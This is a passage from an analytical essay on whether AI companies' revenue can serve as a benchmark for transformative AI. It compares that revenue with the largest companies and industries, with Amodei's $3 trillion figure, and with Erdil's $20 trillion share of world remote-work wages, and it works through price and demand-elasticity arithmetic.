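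The AI Futures Project names several things that could disturb the link between the index and revenue. A company can raise its sales without a better model by giving customers more of its computing power or by charging higher margins. Even if those stay constant, each extra point may not multiply revenue by the same amount. The forecasters allow for this by assuming that revenue is now growing five- to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold. With the index rising at 15 points a year, a tenfold increase in revenue then takes about 18 to 21 points, which puts $1 trillion 19 to 23 points away.

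Later evidence also suggests that 15 points for each tenfold increase in revenue is too few. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of Anthropic's internal models. The models had gained about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15 before, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). At that rate, they would have gained about 24 points in the first ten months of 2026. Anthropic's revenue rose ninefold in that time, which would be roughly 25 points for each tenfold increase.

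This comparison is rough. METR used Anthropic's own version of the index, which may not match Epoch's point for point, and the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how difficult the tests are assumed to be. Customers also can't buy a model that a company is using only internally, so some of the revenue from those gains may come later. Still, capability apparently grew much faster than before without a matching jump in revenue growth, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring one from the other.

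Kokotajlo's forecasts suggest that the leading company will be earning somewhat less than $1 trillion when it builds an Automated Coder. His median date for the milestone was November 2027, and he reported that the revenue method gave nearly the same date as the model's two other methods. If Anthropic's revenue grew five- to sevenfold a year from $65 billion at the end of July 2026, it would reach about $500 billion to $800 billion by November 2027. This is a rough back-calculation, and the model also lets growth speed up or slow down. His co-authors expected the milestone later, with Halstead's median in January 2029 and Lifland's in January 2030. All three forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

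### Why the forecasters trust coding speed more

Lifland and his co-authors give revenue less weight than coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies work. In Kokotajlo's version, uplift gets about half the weight. The rest goes to revenue and to the model's original method, which extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete.

Their main reason is that they have a much better idea of what uplift an Automated Coder would bring than of what revenue its owner would have. A simple version of the uplift method shows how much this helps. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so that

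months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so the date is May 2028. The final uplift is 32 in the full model's median case, and using 32 instead of 20 delays the date by less than four months. By comparison, a tenfold error in the revenue guess moves the date by a year if revenue grows tenfold annually, and by more if it grows more slowly. Larsen's range allows an error that large in either direction from its midpoint of $1 trillion.

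But present uplift is much harder to measure than present revenue. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found values between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at 4 on average in April. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, a present uplift of 4 implies an Automated Coder in September 2027, and a present uplift of 1.2 implies May 2029. By comparison, an error of 20% in Anthropic's revenue run rate would shift the date by only about five weeks at sixfold growth. The drawback of using revenue is that its final value is uncertain.

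Uplift also has a conceptual weakness. One reader asked the AI Futures Project why a large speed-up should mean that a company could do without its programmers. A tool that makes an engineer 30 times faster may still produce nothing without the engineer. The project replied that AI is gradually taking over more of the work, so uplift is a reasonable sign of how close it is to doing all of it. This is plausible, but it assumes that the last few tasks aren't much harder to automate than the earlier ones.

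Readers also objected to the revenue method, and their most important objection concerns competition. If several companies have models of about the same quality, each has to keep prices low to hold on to its customers. Models could then become much more capable while the leading company's revenue hardly grew. An Automated Coder might arrive with sales far below the level the forecasters had guessed, and the revenue method would give a date that was too late. This is a serious possibility, since falling prices can keep revenue low even when people's use of AI is growing rapidly.

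Another reader worried that revenue could instead lead forecasters to expect the milestone too early. Some 2026 revenue comes from businesses that are only trying AI out, and some comes from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers. This kind of revenue could keep growing even if models stopped improving, and forecasters could mistake it for progress. Because the two errors push in opposite directions, forecasts based on revenue might still be about right on average, but nobody can tell in advance which error will be larger.

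By November the forecasters had changed their predicted dates, but not because of revenue. They credited METR's report on Anthropic more than any other evidence, and none of the five simple extrapolations in their update uses sales. Lifland and colleagues now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They call AI researchers superhuman if a company would rather have only them than the world's best human researchers without AI. An AI that passed this test would meet Larsen's definition of AGI, or come very close.

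At the end of 2027, Anthropic's run rate would be about $225 billion if growth continued at the rate of recent months, and $1.2 trillion with tenfold growth. Both figures are within Larsen's range, so his second premise may well be true. But even $1.2 trillion is only about 1% of gross world product. By then, AI could be doing most AI research while most of its effects on the rest of the economy are still to come.

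## Matching the largest companies and industries

Forecasters often compare AI's revenue with that of a company or industry that is already large. By this informal test, AI counts as economically major once it earns as much as, for example, the largest technology company or the world's advertising industry. Nobody seems to have argued that one company or industry is the right comparison, and the candidates' revenues range from about $400 billion a year to several trillion.

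### The companies and sectors

The last column of the table compares companies with Anthropic, whose run rate was $81 billion in October 2026. It compares sectors with the whole generative AI industry, which was earning about $175 billion a year in June.

| Comparison | Annual size | Kind of figure | Multiple of AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, the largest company | just over $713 billion (2025) | Sales | 8.8 |
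| Apple, the largest technology company if Amazon counts as a retailer | $416 billion (year to September 2025) | Sales | 5.1 |
| Advertising | $1.3 trillion (2026) | Sales | 7.4 |
| Software | $1.47 trillion (2026) | Sales | 8.4 |
| Semiconductors | $1.80 trillion (2026) | Sales | 10 |
| Oil, without natural gas | about $2.5 trillion (a normal year) | Sales | 14 |
| Farming, with forestry and fishing | about $5 trillion | Value added | not comparable |

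Amazon narrowly overtook Walmart for first place in the Global 500, Fortune's (2026) annual ranking of companies by revenue. Walmart sold $713.2 billion in the year to January 2026, according to TTNews' *Amazon Dethrones Walmart as World’s Biggest Company by Sales*, which attributes Amazon's rise mostly to its cloud-computing business. That business is a good reason to call Amazon a technology company, which would also make it the largest technology company by revenue. Otherwise, the largest is Apple, one place ahead of Alphabet in Fortune's (2026) American list.

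The advertising total is a forecast from WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) and excludes American political advertising. The software figure is the research firm Gartner's estimate of customers' spending, reported in IANS's *AI investments to drive global IT spending to $6.37 trillion* (2026). For semiconductors, the table uses the December forecast from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), reported in EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026).

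The oil figure is rougher. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) puts energy sales at around 2% of GDP in normal times, and 2% of gross world product is about $2.5 trillion. Natural gas would add an amount that depends heavily on regional prices.

Farming has no multiple because its figure is value added, meaning sales minus what farms pay other firms for seed, fuel and other inputs. The World Bank puts it at roughly 4% of world GDP. Farms' total sales are larger, so AI revenue of $5 trillion would not show that AI had overtaken farming.

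Mixing sales with value added is the most common error in comparisons like these. For example, Fortune (2026) describes the $43.1 trillion in revenue of the Global 500 as more than a third of the world's GDP. The arithmetic is correct, but these companies don't produce a third of world output, because they pay much of their revenue to other firms, including one another. UnitedHealth, an American health insurer in the top five, passes most of its premiums on to hospitals, doctors and drug companies.

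A rough calculation shows how large the error is. A firm's value added is mainly its wages and profits, plus depreciation, interest and taxes. The 500 companies employ 70.2 million people and made $3.39 trillion in profit. If average pay were $60,000, wages and profits would come to $7.6 trillion, or about 6% of gross world product. The other items would raise this somewhat, but the total would probably still be far below a third.

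### When AI companies would catch up

In August 2026 You and Bye wrote that, on trend, the leading AI companies were one to two years from matching the largest technology companies. This is roughly right for Apple. If Anthropic's run rate tripled every year from its October level, it would pass Apple's $416 billion in April 2028. If it grew at the slower pace of August to October, it would do so in September 2028. It would pass Amazon in October 2028 at the faster pace and April 2029 at the slower one, so You and Bye were slightly optimistic if Amazon counts as a technology company.

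These dates assume that Apple and Amazon stop growing. Amazon's sales rose 12% in 2025, and if they keep rising at that rate they will reach about $1 trillion in 2028. Anthropic would then not catch up until early 2029, even if its revenue tripled every year.

Goldman Sachs's projections for Anthropic imply a longer wait. Anthropic's annual sales would pass Apple's current level in 2029 but would probably still be below Amazon's current level in 2030.

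The AI industry as a whole would need to grow by a smaller multiple. Its $175 billion in revenue would match today's advertising industry in the spring of 2028 if it tripled each year, or in the spring of 2029 if it doubled each year.

Even the later dates would be remarkably early by the standards of other companies. Amazon, founded in 1994, took three decades to become the largest company by revenue. Anthropic, founded in 2021, could match it in about eight years. Generative AI revenue is on a path about three times as steep as those of the internet, mobile apps and cloud computing at the same age, according to Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, a summary of research by Exponential View. This speed is some evidence that AI is unusual, but the parity test doesn't measure speed, so a sector that took fifty years to reach $1.3 trillion would also pass.

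### Industries that grow because of AI

The semiconductor industry is an awkward comparison because AI companies' spending on computing becomes chip makers' revenue. Chip sales were about $796 billion in 2025. WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026), published in June, forecast $1.51 trillion for 2026. By December WSTS had raised that forecast to $1.80 trillion and expected $2.60 trillion in 2027. EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to demand for memory chips in AI data centers. Gartner (2026) estimates that AI data centers' share of chip revenue is 36.5% in 2026 and will be more than 53% by 2030.

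When the comparison is growing too, the time to parity is

years = ln(sector's sales / AI revenue) / ln(AI's growth factor / sector's growth factor)

If AI revenue tripled every year and chip sales stayed at $1.80 trillion, the two would be equal in the summer of 2028. If chip sales instead kept growing by 44% a year, the rate WSTS expects for 2027, AI revenue would catch up a year later. If AI revenue only doubled each year while chip sales grew that fast, it would not catch up until 2033. Chip sales are unlikely to grow by 44% a year for that long, but a boom in AI investment could still delay the date by raising chip sales.

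Part of the increase in chip sales also comes from higher prices. Gartner expects memory revenue to rise from $220 billion in 2025 to $837 billion in 2026, while revenue from all other chips rises by 22%. Demand from data centers more than doubled memory prices over twelve months, according to 凤凰网's *全球IT支出明年首破7万亿美元，AI基础设施和内存涨价是两大推手* (2026). So the industry's sales can double without customers getting twice as many chips.

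Revenue from advertising in AI-generated search results would count as both AI revenue and advertising revenue. WPP Media expects it to grow from $5.1 billion in 2026 to more than $100 billion by 2030.

One remedy is to compare AI revenue with an industry's sales in a fixed earlier year. If AI revenue tripled annually, it would pass the chip industry's 2025 sales in late 2027. But the choice of year is then as arbitrary as the choice of industry. A forecaster can make AI look big by comparing it with chip sales in 2025, or small by comparing it with all spending on information technology, which Gartner (2026) puts at $6.37 trillion for 2026, eight times those chip sales.

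### Amodei's $3 trillion

The best-known dispute over such a comparison concerns *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He considers what would happen if companies built a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning a vast number of AI systems with a very wide range of expert abilities. He doesn't think it much of a stretch to imagine "AI companies, semiconductor companies, and perhaps downstream application companies" with revenue of about $3 trillion a year and a value of about $30 trillion. The revenue figure is similar in scale to his podcast forecast for 2030.

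One critic replied that this was very little money for a technology that would transform the world. Listed technology companies already had about $7 trillion in revenue and a combined value of more than $40 trillion. If Amodei meant the whole AI sector, he was predicting that it would be smaller than today's technology sector. If he meant one company, its revenue would be about 8 times Alphabet's and its value almost 7 times Nvidia's, but the critic didn't consider that transformative either. The critic also placed the economic value between the outputs of Italy and France, but admitted that comparing revenue with GDP is awkward.

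The $7 trillion seems about right. Gartner's total for 2026 is a little lower, and its forecast for 2027 is $7.35 trillion (Gibson, 2026, *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027*). These totals measure customers' spending, including about $1.35 trillion on communications services, so they aren't quite the same as the revenue of listed companies.

It is less clear whose revenue Amodei meant. His list of companies suggests a sector, but a footnote derives the $3 trillion for a single company:

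1. All the labor in the economy is worth about $60 trillion a year.
2. A company with a quarter of that market would supply labor that now costs $15 trillion.
3. If it charged a fifth of what people cost, it would earn $3 trillion.

His remarks about wealth also fit a single company better than a whole sector. He expects personal fortunes "well into the trillions", and someone who owned a tenth of a $30 trillion company would have $3 trillion. One person seems much less likely to own a tenth of an entire sector.

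If Amodei meant one company, the critic's conclusion is wrong. In his example, a single firm does work that now earns a quarter of the world's pay, and its revenue looks small only because it sells that work at an 80% discount. With a few competitors of similar size, AI would be doing most of the work that people now do for wages, which is one way to meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI.

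But revenue of $3 trillion wouldn't by itself imply the transformation in Amodei's example, which comes from his assumptions about price and market share. A company could also earn $3 trillion by supplying 10% of the world's labor at half the human price, or 5% at the full price. In either case, people would still be doing most of the work.

The critic has a much stronger case if the $3 trillion covers the whole sector. Gartner forecast in November 2026 that spending on AI would rise 47.5% in 2027 to $4 trillion, which implies about $2.7 trillion in 2026. By this broad measure, the sector will probably pass Amodei's figure in 2027, whether or not anyone has built a "country of geniuses" by then. Infrastructure makes up 59% of the 2027 total, and cloud and AI companies buy much of it in the hope of future sales. Customers pay much less than the total to use AI.

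The critic considered several explanations for the low figure, including that most of the gains from AI would go to people outside the sector. That explanation fits the rest of Amodei's essay, which describes a scenario in which GDP grows by 10–20% a year. If world GDP grew by 10%, output would rise by more than $12 trillion in the first year, four times the $3 trillion in revenue. Amodei also gives the $3 trillion figure in a passage about the concentration of wealth and never proposes it as the level at which AI becomes transformative. Treating it as his revenue threshold understates his expectations for AI.

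### How much sales say about importance

Economists have a precise version of the idea that an industry's sales reflect its importance. Hulten's theorem, from 1978, gives the effect of a small change in one industry on the whole economy:

percentage change in output = (industry's sales / GDP) × percentage change in industry's efficiency

If oil sales are 2% of GDP and oil producers become 1% less efficient, total output falls by 0.02%. Dividing sales by GDP is correct here, even though sales include inputs from other firms, because a change in efficiency affects how much an industry produces from all its inputs, including those it buys.

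The theorem assumes a competitive economy and is reliable only for small changes. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2017) illustrates the problem with Walmart and electricity production, which each then had sales of roughly 4% of American GDP. (Their later summary, EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda*, puts both at roughly 3%.) By Hulten's formula, the same percentage loss of efficiency at either would do the same damage. But if Walmart closed, its customers could shop elsewhere after some disruption, whereas almost nothing, including other shops, could keep running if electricity production stopped.

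Farming is an even clearer case. Farms account for less than 1% of American GDP and employ 1–2% of the workforce, but everybody has to eat. Food is cheap because farmers produce plenty of it, and a serious shortage would quickly make farming a much larger share of the economy.

This happened with oil, whose sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980 after a series of supply disruptions. By then, another disruption of the same size would have done four times as much damage as in 1972. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the oil shocks cut world output by 0.61%, almost three times the 0.23% that the simple formula gives. Oil sales rose because oil was scarce and buyers couldn't easily replace it, not because it had become more useful.

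Baqaee and Farhi find that when industries depend on one another, losing a crucial input does more damage than the formula predicts, but getting more of it does less good, because other inputs become the bottleneck. A factory stops without electricity, but doubling its supply may add almost nothing to its output. AI's arrival is a gain, so the damage from a blackout is a poor guide to its benefits, and AI's resemblance to electricity doesn't imply that it will have huge effects at modest sales. AI could still escape this limit if it can do the work of so many other industries that few bottlenecks remain.

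Businesses might come to depend on AI as heavily as they depend on electricity without depending as heavily on any one AI company. If Anthropic shut down, many of its customers could switch to OpenAI. Anthropic could therefore match Amazon's sales and still be fairly easy to replace.

An industry's share of the economy can also be a misleading measure of how much it has changed. Amodei notes that 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago. Machines then took over most of the farm work, and the people they replaced moved to factories and later to offices. Few changes have altered work more, but farming's share of the economy shrank as it happened. AI revenue could shrink as a share of the economy in a similar way if AI becomes very cheap.

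If AI revenue matches the advertising industry's in 2028, that will be good evidence that AI has become a major industry, because customers will have decided it is worth $1.3 trillion a year to them. It won't show that economic growth has changed, because an industry's effect on growth depends on how fast it improves as well as on its sales. AI's sales would be about 1% of gross world product, so by Hulten's formula a 10% improvement in AI would add roughly 0.1% to world output. A 10% improvement in advertising would add just as much, but advertising rarely improves that quickly.

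Matching the revenue of the largest companies or industries would also not show whether customers were paying for tools that help their employees or for systems that replace them. Distinguishing the two would require data on employment and wages.

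## AI revenue as a share of the world's wages

The world's workers earn roughly $66 trillion a year. If AI companies mainly sell work, this total is a natural benchmark for their revenue. It is a better one than Amazon's sales or the advertising industry's, because most people's idea of a transformed economy includes machines doing much of what people are now paid to do. However, it is hard to estimate how much AI companies would earn for the work their systems do.

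### Erdil's $20 trillion

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, proposed a threshold of $20 trillion a year. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, wanted to know when AI would fully automate remote work, meaning the jobs that people could do entirely from home. He estimated what those jobs pay:

1. Labor receives about 60% of US GDP.
2. Jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, so they pay about $7.4 trillion a year.
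3. The US produces about a quarter of gross world product. Multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion for the world.
4. In most other countries, such jobs make up a smaller part of the wage bill, so $20 trillion seems more reasonable.

The 46% figure comes from Dingel and Neiman's *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020). They used surveys of American workers in nearly 1,000 occupations and ruled out any occupation that clearly couldn't be done at home, for example because most of its workers were outdoors every day or because handling objects was very important. The remaining jobs were 37% of the American total but accounted for 46% of wages, because they pay better than average.

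Dingel and Neiman estimated how many jobs can be done from home, which is only a rough guide to what AI could do. They call their estimate an upper bound because they ignored conditions that make working from home difficult but not impossible. They counted 98% of America's 8.8 million teachers as able to work remotely, and excluding those teachers would cut the estimate from 37% to about 31%. On the other hand, they ruled out occupations with 14% of all jobs because of just one condition, most often working directly with the public, and AI can already do some of that work over the phone. The method also classifies whole jobs rather than tasks, so a nurse's paperwork counts as work that nobody can do remotely.

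### The date Erdil got

Erdil extrapolated revenue because he found no better trend. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, and extending the decline in labor's share of the US economy would give a date a century or more away. Worldwide, labor's share of GDP fell from 53.0% in 2015 to 52.6% in 2025, according to International Labour Organization estimates in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, the share would take more than 600 years to halve.

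He used Nvidia's revenue because the company publishes quarterly accounts and sells chips to nearly everyone who builds AI. If its sales kept growing exponentially, they would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years, which means 2032 or 2033. Customers spent roughly $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024, so reaching $20 trillion would take 7.6 doublings, or almost one a year.

Nvidia's revenue is an odd measure to use with a threshold built from wages. Employers who replaced their staff with AI would pay AI companies, and only part of that money would go to a chip maker. If Nvidia received a third of it, $20 trillion of automated work would bring Nvidia less than $7 trillion, and the extrapolated date would come about 1.7 years sooner. But much of what Nvidia sells today is for data centers that companies are building ahead of demand, so its revenue could also rise before AI does the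 corresponding work.

Erdil didn't believe the exponential extrapolation. Nvidia's growth had been closer to linear since early 2023, with annualized revenue rising by about $20 billion each quarter. At that rate, revenue would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion. Erdil thought this far too pessimistic, but he took the linear trend as a sign that growth was slowing. He also cited internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion, but by his count has doubled at most twice since then after inflation. He therefore preferred a projection in which growth slows as revenue rises.

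Erdil put the chance of full remote-work automation within ten years at about 30%, and his median was about 20 years, or 2045. He doesn't seem to have been very confident in that number. On an Epoch AI podcast from around the same time, he gave about 30 years for an AI that could do any remote job. Matthew Barnett, then a colleague, compared forecasts with him on the podcast and expected faster progress.

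Erdil also said on the podcast that he had been too pessimistic about revenue, and that this had changed his mind more than AI's progress in mathematics or programming. In November 2023 he had guessed that the leading AI companies might be earning $30 billion to $100 billion a year in ten years. By the time of the podcast, he expected them to reach that range around 2028 or 2029. Anthropic reached $81 billion in October 2026, earlier than even his revised guess.

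The slowdown he expected may still come, but AI companies' sales have grown faster since he wrote. The generative AI industry was earning $175 billion a year in June 2026 and would have to grow 114-fold to reach $20 trillion. It would get there in the autumn of 2030 if revenue tripled every year, and in the spring of 2033 if revenue doubled, which is close to the date Erdil got from Nvidia's figures. At 25% growth a year, it would get there in 2047.

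### The wage bill in 2026

Erdil's figure of $7.4 trillion implies a US GDP of about $26.8 trillion, which was already somewhat out of date in 2025. Using the same percentages and Voronoi's 2026 GDP figure of $32.64 trillion, American jobs that people can do from home now pay about $9 trillion.

Using labor's share of world GDP makes more sense than applying the American share everywhere. The ILO's measure of labor's share is suitably broad. According to Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026), it includes wages, benefits in kind and employers' social contributions, plus the part of self-employed people's income that pays for their work. The table applies this share to the IMF's April projection for gross world product.

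| | Erdil's figures | 2026 output, 60% labor share | 2026 output, ILO labor share (52.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross world product | $107 trillion (implied) | $126 trillion | $126 trillion |
| Wage bill for all work | $64 trillion (implied) | $76 trillion | $66 trillion |
| Remote-capable work, at the US proportion | $30 trillion | $35 trillion | $31 trillion |
| After Erdil's cut of a third | $20 trillion | $23 trillion | $20 trillion |

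So Erdil's $20 trillion survives the update. Output has grown by almost a fifth, but the lower labor share cancels that out.

The $66 trillion estimate is probably a little low. The ILO converts the fall in labor's share into dollars adjusted for purchasing power, which suggests it also weights countries by output adjusted for purchasing power when it averages their labor shares. This would give poorer countries more weight than market exchange rates would, and would probably lower the average, because labor's share in the least developed countries is below the world average.

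Erdil's cut of a third is a guess, but it can be checked against Dingel and Neiman's work. They applied their classification to 85 other countries and found that in those with less than a third of America's GDP per person, the share of jobs that people can do from home may be only half as large as in the US. If such countries pay 40% of the world's wages and the rest resemble the US, the cut should be a fifth, and the threshold becomes about $24 trillion. Given how rough the 46% is, the difference between $20 trillion and $24 trillion matters little. It moves the date by two months if revenue triples every year and by three if it doubles.

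### Karnofsky's wage criterion

Nine years before Erdil, Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) included a wage criterion in its definition of transformative AI. The criterion covers AI that can do tasks accounting for "over 50% of total world wages, unaided and for costs in the same range" as employing people.

The criterion concerns what AI can do, so AI could meet it before anyone paid for its work. If customers then paid AI companies today's human wages for half of all paid work, those companies would collect about $33 trillion a year. AI could therefore meet the criterion at any annual revenue from zero to $33 trillion.

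Karnofsky also fixed the list of tasks in 2016. If AI does more than half of them and the people who did them find other work, wage statistics may look normal, but AI will still meet the criterion. This is sensible because the industrial revolution worked in much the same way. Farm machinery would come close to passing a version of the test written 250 years ago, when most Americans lived on farms, but a tractor usually needs a driver and Karnofsky wanted the work done unaided.

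Automating all remote work would not be enough to meet the wage criterion. Jobs that can be done remotely pay between $20 trillion and $24 trillion of the world's $66 trillion wage bill, or 30–37%. Even in the US, the share is only 46%. AI would also have to do much physical work, or many of the desk tasks in jobs such as nursing. Erdil's threshold is therefore easier to reach, and an economy could do so while people still earned most of the world's pay.

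AI that could do every remote job might well qualify as transformative under Karnofsky's description of AI scientists. He thought anything fitting his detailed definition would quite likely cause a change like the industrial revolution. In 2016 he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more.

Weighting tasks by wages may also undervalue research. The usual argument is that a researcher's salary is a tiny part of what the research is worth, because most of the benefit goes to people who never pay for it. Erdil doesn't find this very plausible, and both he and Barnett think the weighting is about right. Barnett pointed out that very little of the economy's pay goes to biologists, and he expects AI's main effect to come from huge amounts of ordinary work. He also argued that even if research were worth far more than researchers are paid, an AI company wouldn't collect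 that benefit either, so it would have little reason to spend most of its computing power on biology.

Barnett's reply is a good argument about what AI companies will sell, but it also gives forecasters a reason to doubt revenue as a sign of transformation. If research is worth far more than it earns, AI could change the world through science while its revenue stayed small relative to the world's wages. Something similar could happen if AI sped up AI research first. Erdil estimated a roughly 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled.

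### From automated work to revenue

Erdil set his threshold equal to the wages of the workers AI would replace. This assumes that AI costs as much as people do. Without that assumption,

revenue = share of work automated × AI's price relative to wages × wage bill

The share of work and the price are both measured using wages from before AI arrived. Wages in the affected jobs would fall afterwards, since few employers will pay a bookkeeper $30 an hour if AI keeps the books for $3. The table uses a round wage bill of $60 trillion.

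| Share of work automated | Same price as people | Half the price | A tenth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $300 billion | $30 billion |
| 10% | $6 trillion | $3 trillion | $600 billion | $60 billion |
| 50% | $30 trillion | $15 trillion | $3 trillion | $300 billion |
| 100% | $60 trillion | $30 trillion | $6 trillion | $600 billion |

AI's revenue depends on how much of the world's work it does and how its price compares with human wages. If AI does half of the world's work, its revenue would be $30 trillion at the full human wage, or $3 trillion at a tenth of it. At a hundredth of the wage, AI could do everybody's job and still bring in less than Amazon's annual sales. The same calculation gives $3 trillion for the company Amodei describes, which does a quarter of the world's work at a fifth of the human wage.

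By the same formula, today's revenue is consistent with AI doing very different shares of the world's work. The generative AI industry's $175 billion is 0.26% of the wage bill. If all of that money paid for work that people used to do, AI would be doing 0.26% of the world's work if it charged as much as people do, 2.6% if it charged a tenth as much, and 26% if it charged a hundredth as much. The 26% share is hard to reconcile with the ILO's figures, which show no collapse in labor income, but revenue alone can't rule it out.

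A company with no competitors could charge nearly the full human wage for its AI's work, or more if the AI worked faster or better than the people it replaced. Competition would push the price down toward the cost of running the AI, which differs enormously between tasks. By Erdil's estimates, computers may be billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but they were less than 10 times faster at the research tasks AI agents could do in 2025.

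Companies usually first automate the tasks where machines have the biggest advantage. When AI becomes good enough at the last remote job, it may do that job at nearly the human price, but it will be doing many of the earlier jobs for almost nothing. Suppose that a third of remote work sells at 90% of the human price, a third at 10% and a third at 0.1%. The average is about a third of the human price, so full automation of Erdil's $20 trillion of work brings in $6.7 trillion.

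### A reply that puts the threshold at $2 trillion

One reply to Erdil's essay made the same point with rounder numbers. AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year in the spring of 2025, their revenue was tripling annually, and they might keep 10% of the value they create. Automating $20 trillion of remote work would then bring them $2 trillion. Revenue would have to grow a hundredfold, which would take 4.2 years of tripling, until 2029.

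The writer was skeptical of extrapolating revenue and gave only a 30% chance that it would grow exponentially or faster until it reached $2 trillion. The writer concluded only that full automation within four years looked quite plausible. Another comment in the discussion gave a 65–70% chance of full automation within ten years, compared with Erdil's 30%.

So far, revenue is ahead of the reply's trend. Tripling every year from $20 billion would have brought it to about $70 billion by June 2026, but the estimate for that date is $175 billion, although the two figures may not cover the same companies. From $175 billion, revenue would only need to double every year to reach $2 trillion by the end of 2029.

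The lower threshold explains much less of the disagreement than it seems to. If Erdil had used $2 trillion, his exponential extrapolation from Nvidia would have given roughly four years, the same as the reply. But he would still have expected growth to slow, which is why his forecast is as long as 20 years.

The reply's 10% is a guess, and it could mean two things. Customers might pay a tenth of the human price for AI's work, spending $2 trillion in total. Or they might pay half the human price, spending $10 trillion, with four-fifths of the money going to cloud companies and application makers and the remaining $2 trillion to the companies that develop the models. A forecaster who uses the $2 trillion threshold should decide which of these it means before checking whether revenue has reached it.

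### Cheaper work, and more of it

The formula so far assumes that customers buy the same amount of work however little it costs. They would probably buy more. Economists describe this with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant *e*,

revenue = share of work automated × (relative price)^(1 − e) × wage bill

Take half of a $60 trillion wage bill again, at a tenth of the human price:

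| Elasticity | Work bought, compared with before | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same amount | $3 trillion |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | $9.5 trillion |
| 1 | 10 times as much | $30 trillion |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | $95 trillion |

At an elasticity of 1, the price of AI has no effect on revenue, so Erdil's total is right even if his assumption of wage parity is wrong. Above 1, lowering the price raises revenue. The $95 trillion in the last row is about three-quarters of today's gross world product, so customers could pay it only if the economy had grown enormously.

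Demand is surely more elastic for some kinds of work than others. A company with cheap programmers can always find more software to write, but it needs only one set of annual accounts. The price of a given level of AI ability has been falling fast while sales have multiplied, which suggests high elasticity so far. But the models also improved, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from lower prices.

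An elasticity above 1 seems unlikely to last once AI does half of all work. Other inputs would become the bottleneck, as Baqaee and Farhi found for industries in general and Erdil argued for mathematics in a discussion with Barnett. A building firm with unlimited free architects would still be limited by its bricklayers, and more drawings would eventually be of no use to it. An elasticity of about 0.5 seems most realistic. AI revenue would then be well below the wages replaced but several times what the simple formula gives.

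AI can also earn money from work that nobody was paid to do before. A parent may buy an AI tutor without having considered a human one, and a law firm may have AI read a million documents that would otherwise have stayed in storage. Added to what AI earns by replacing people, this revenue could take AI companies past $20 trillion before they had automated all remote work. It also means that part of today's 0.26% doesn't represent any human job.

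### Scarce computing power

The best reason to expect AI's price to stay near human wages is a possible shortage of chips. Erdil noted that newer systems use far more computing power per task because they reason at length before each answer or action. He expects that AI that can do all remote work will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. If buyers compete for too few chips, they will bid up the price of AI work until it is barely cheaper than hiring someone.

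Erdil's evidence was revenue per chip. In early 2025 the AI industry was earning only about $10,000 a year per H100 equivalent (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit of computing power). Revenue per chip was roughly equal to gross world product per person, and it hadn't risen since ChatGPT's launch even though models had become much more capable. He concluded that AI was not yet far more productive than a typical worker.

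A critic in the discussion thought this showed very little, because buyers rent chips until another one barely pays for itself. Revenue per chip would therefore follow the price of chips, regardless of what AI could do. The critic put the rental cost of a human brain's worth of computing power at around $2 an hour, compared with $7 to $100 an hour for an American worker. If AI used that computing power as well as people use their brains, it would cost between 2% and 29% of what a worker costs. The critic agreed, however, that chips would become more expensive as AI became more capable.

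Erdil's own projections also make wage parity by 2045 hard to believe. He expects that in 20 years $10 trillion a year will buy 10²⁶ operations per second. He assumes a brain performs 10¹⁵, so the money would pay for the equivalent of 100 billion brains at $100 a year each. The average worker earns about $18,000 a year. For AI to cost as much as that worker, it would have to use 180 times a brain's computing power, or its sellers would have to charge far more than they pay for computing.

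Revenue of $20 trillion is still possible in that world, because somebody has to pay for $10 trillion of computing every year. But that revenue would come from selling more than ten times as much thinking as all of humanity does, at a tiny fraction of the human price, and would have little to do with the $20 trillion that remote workers now earn.

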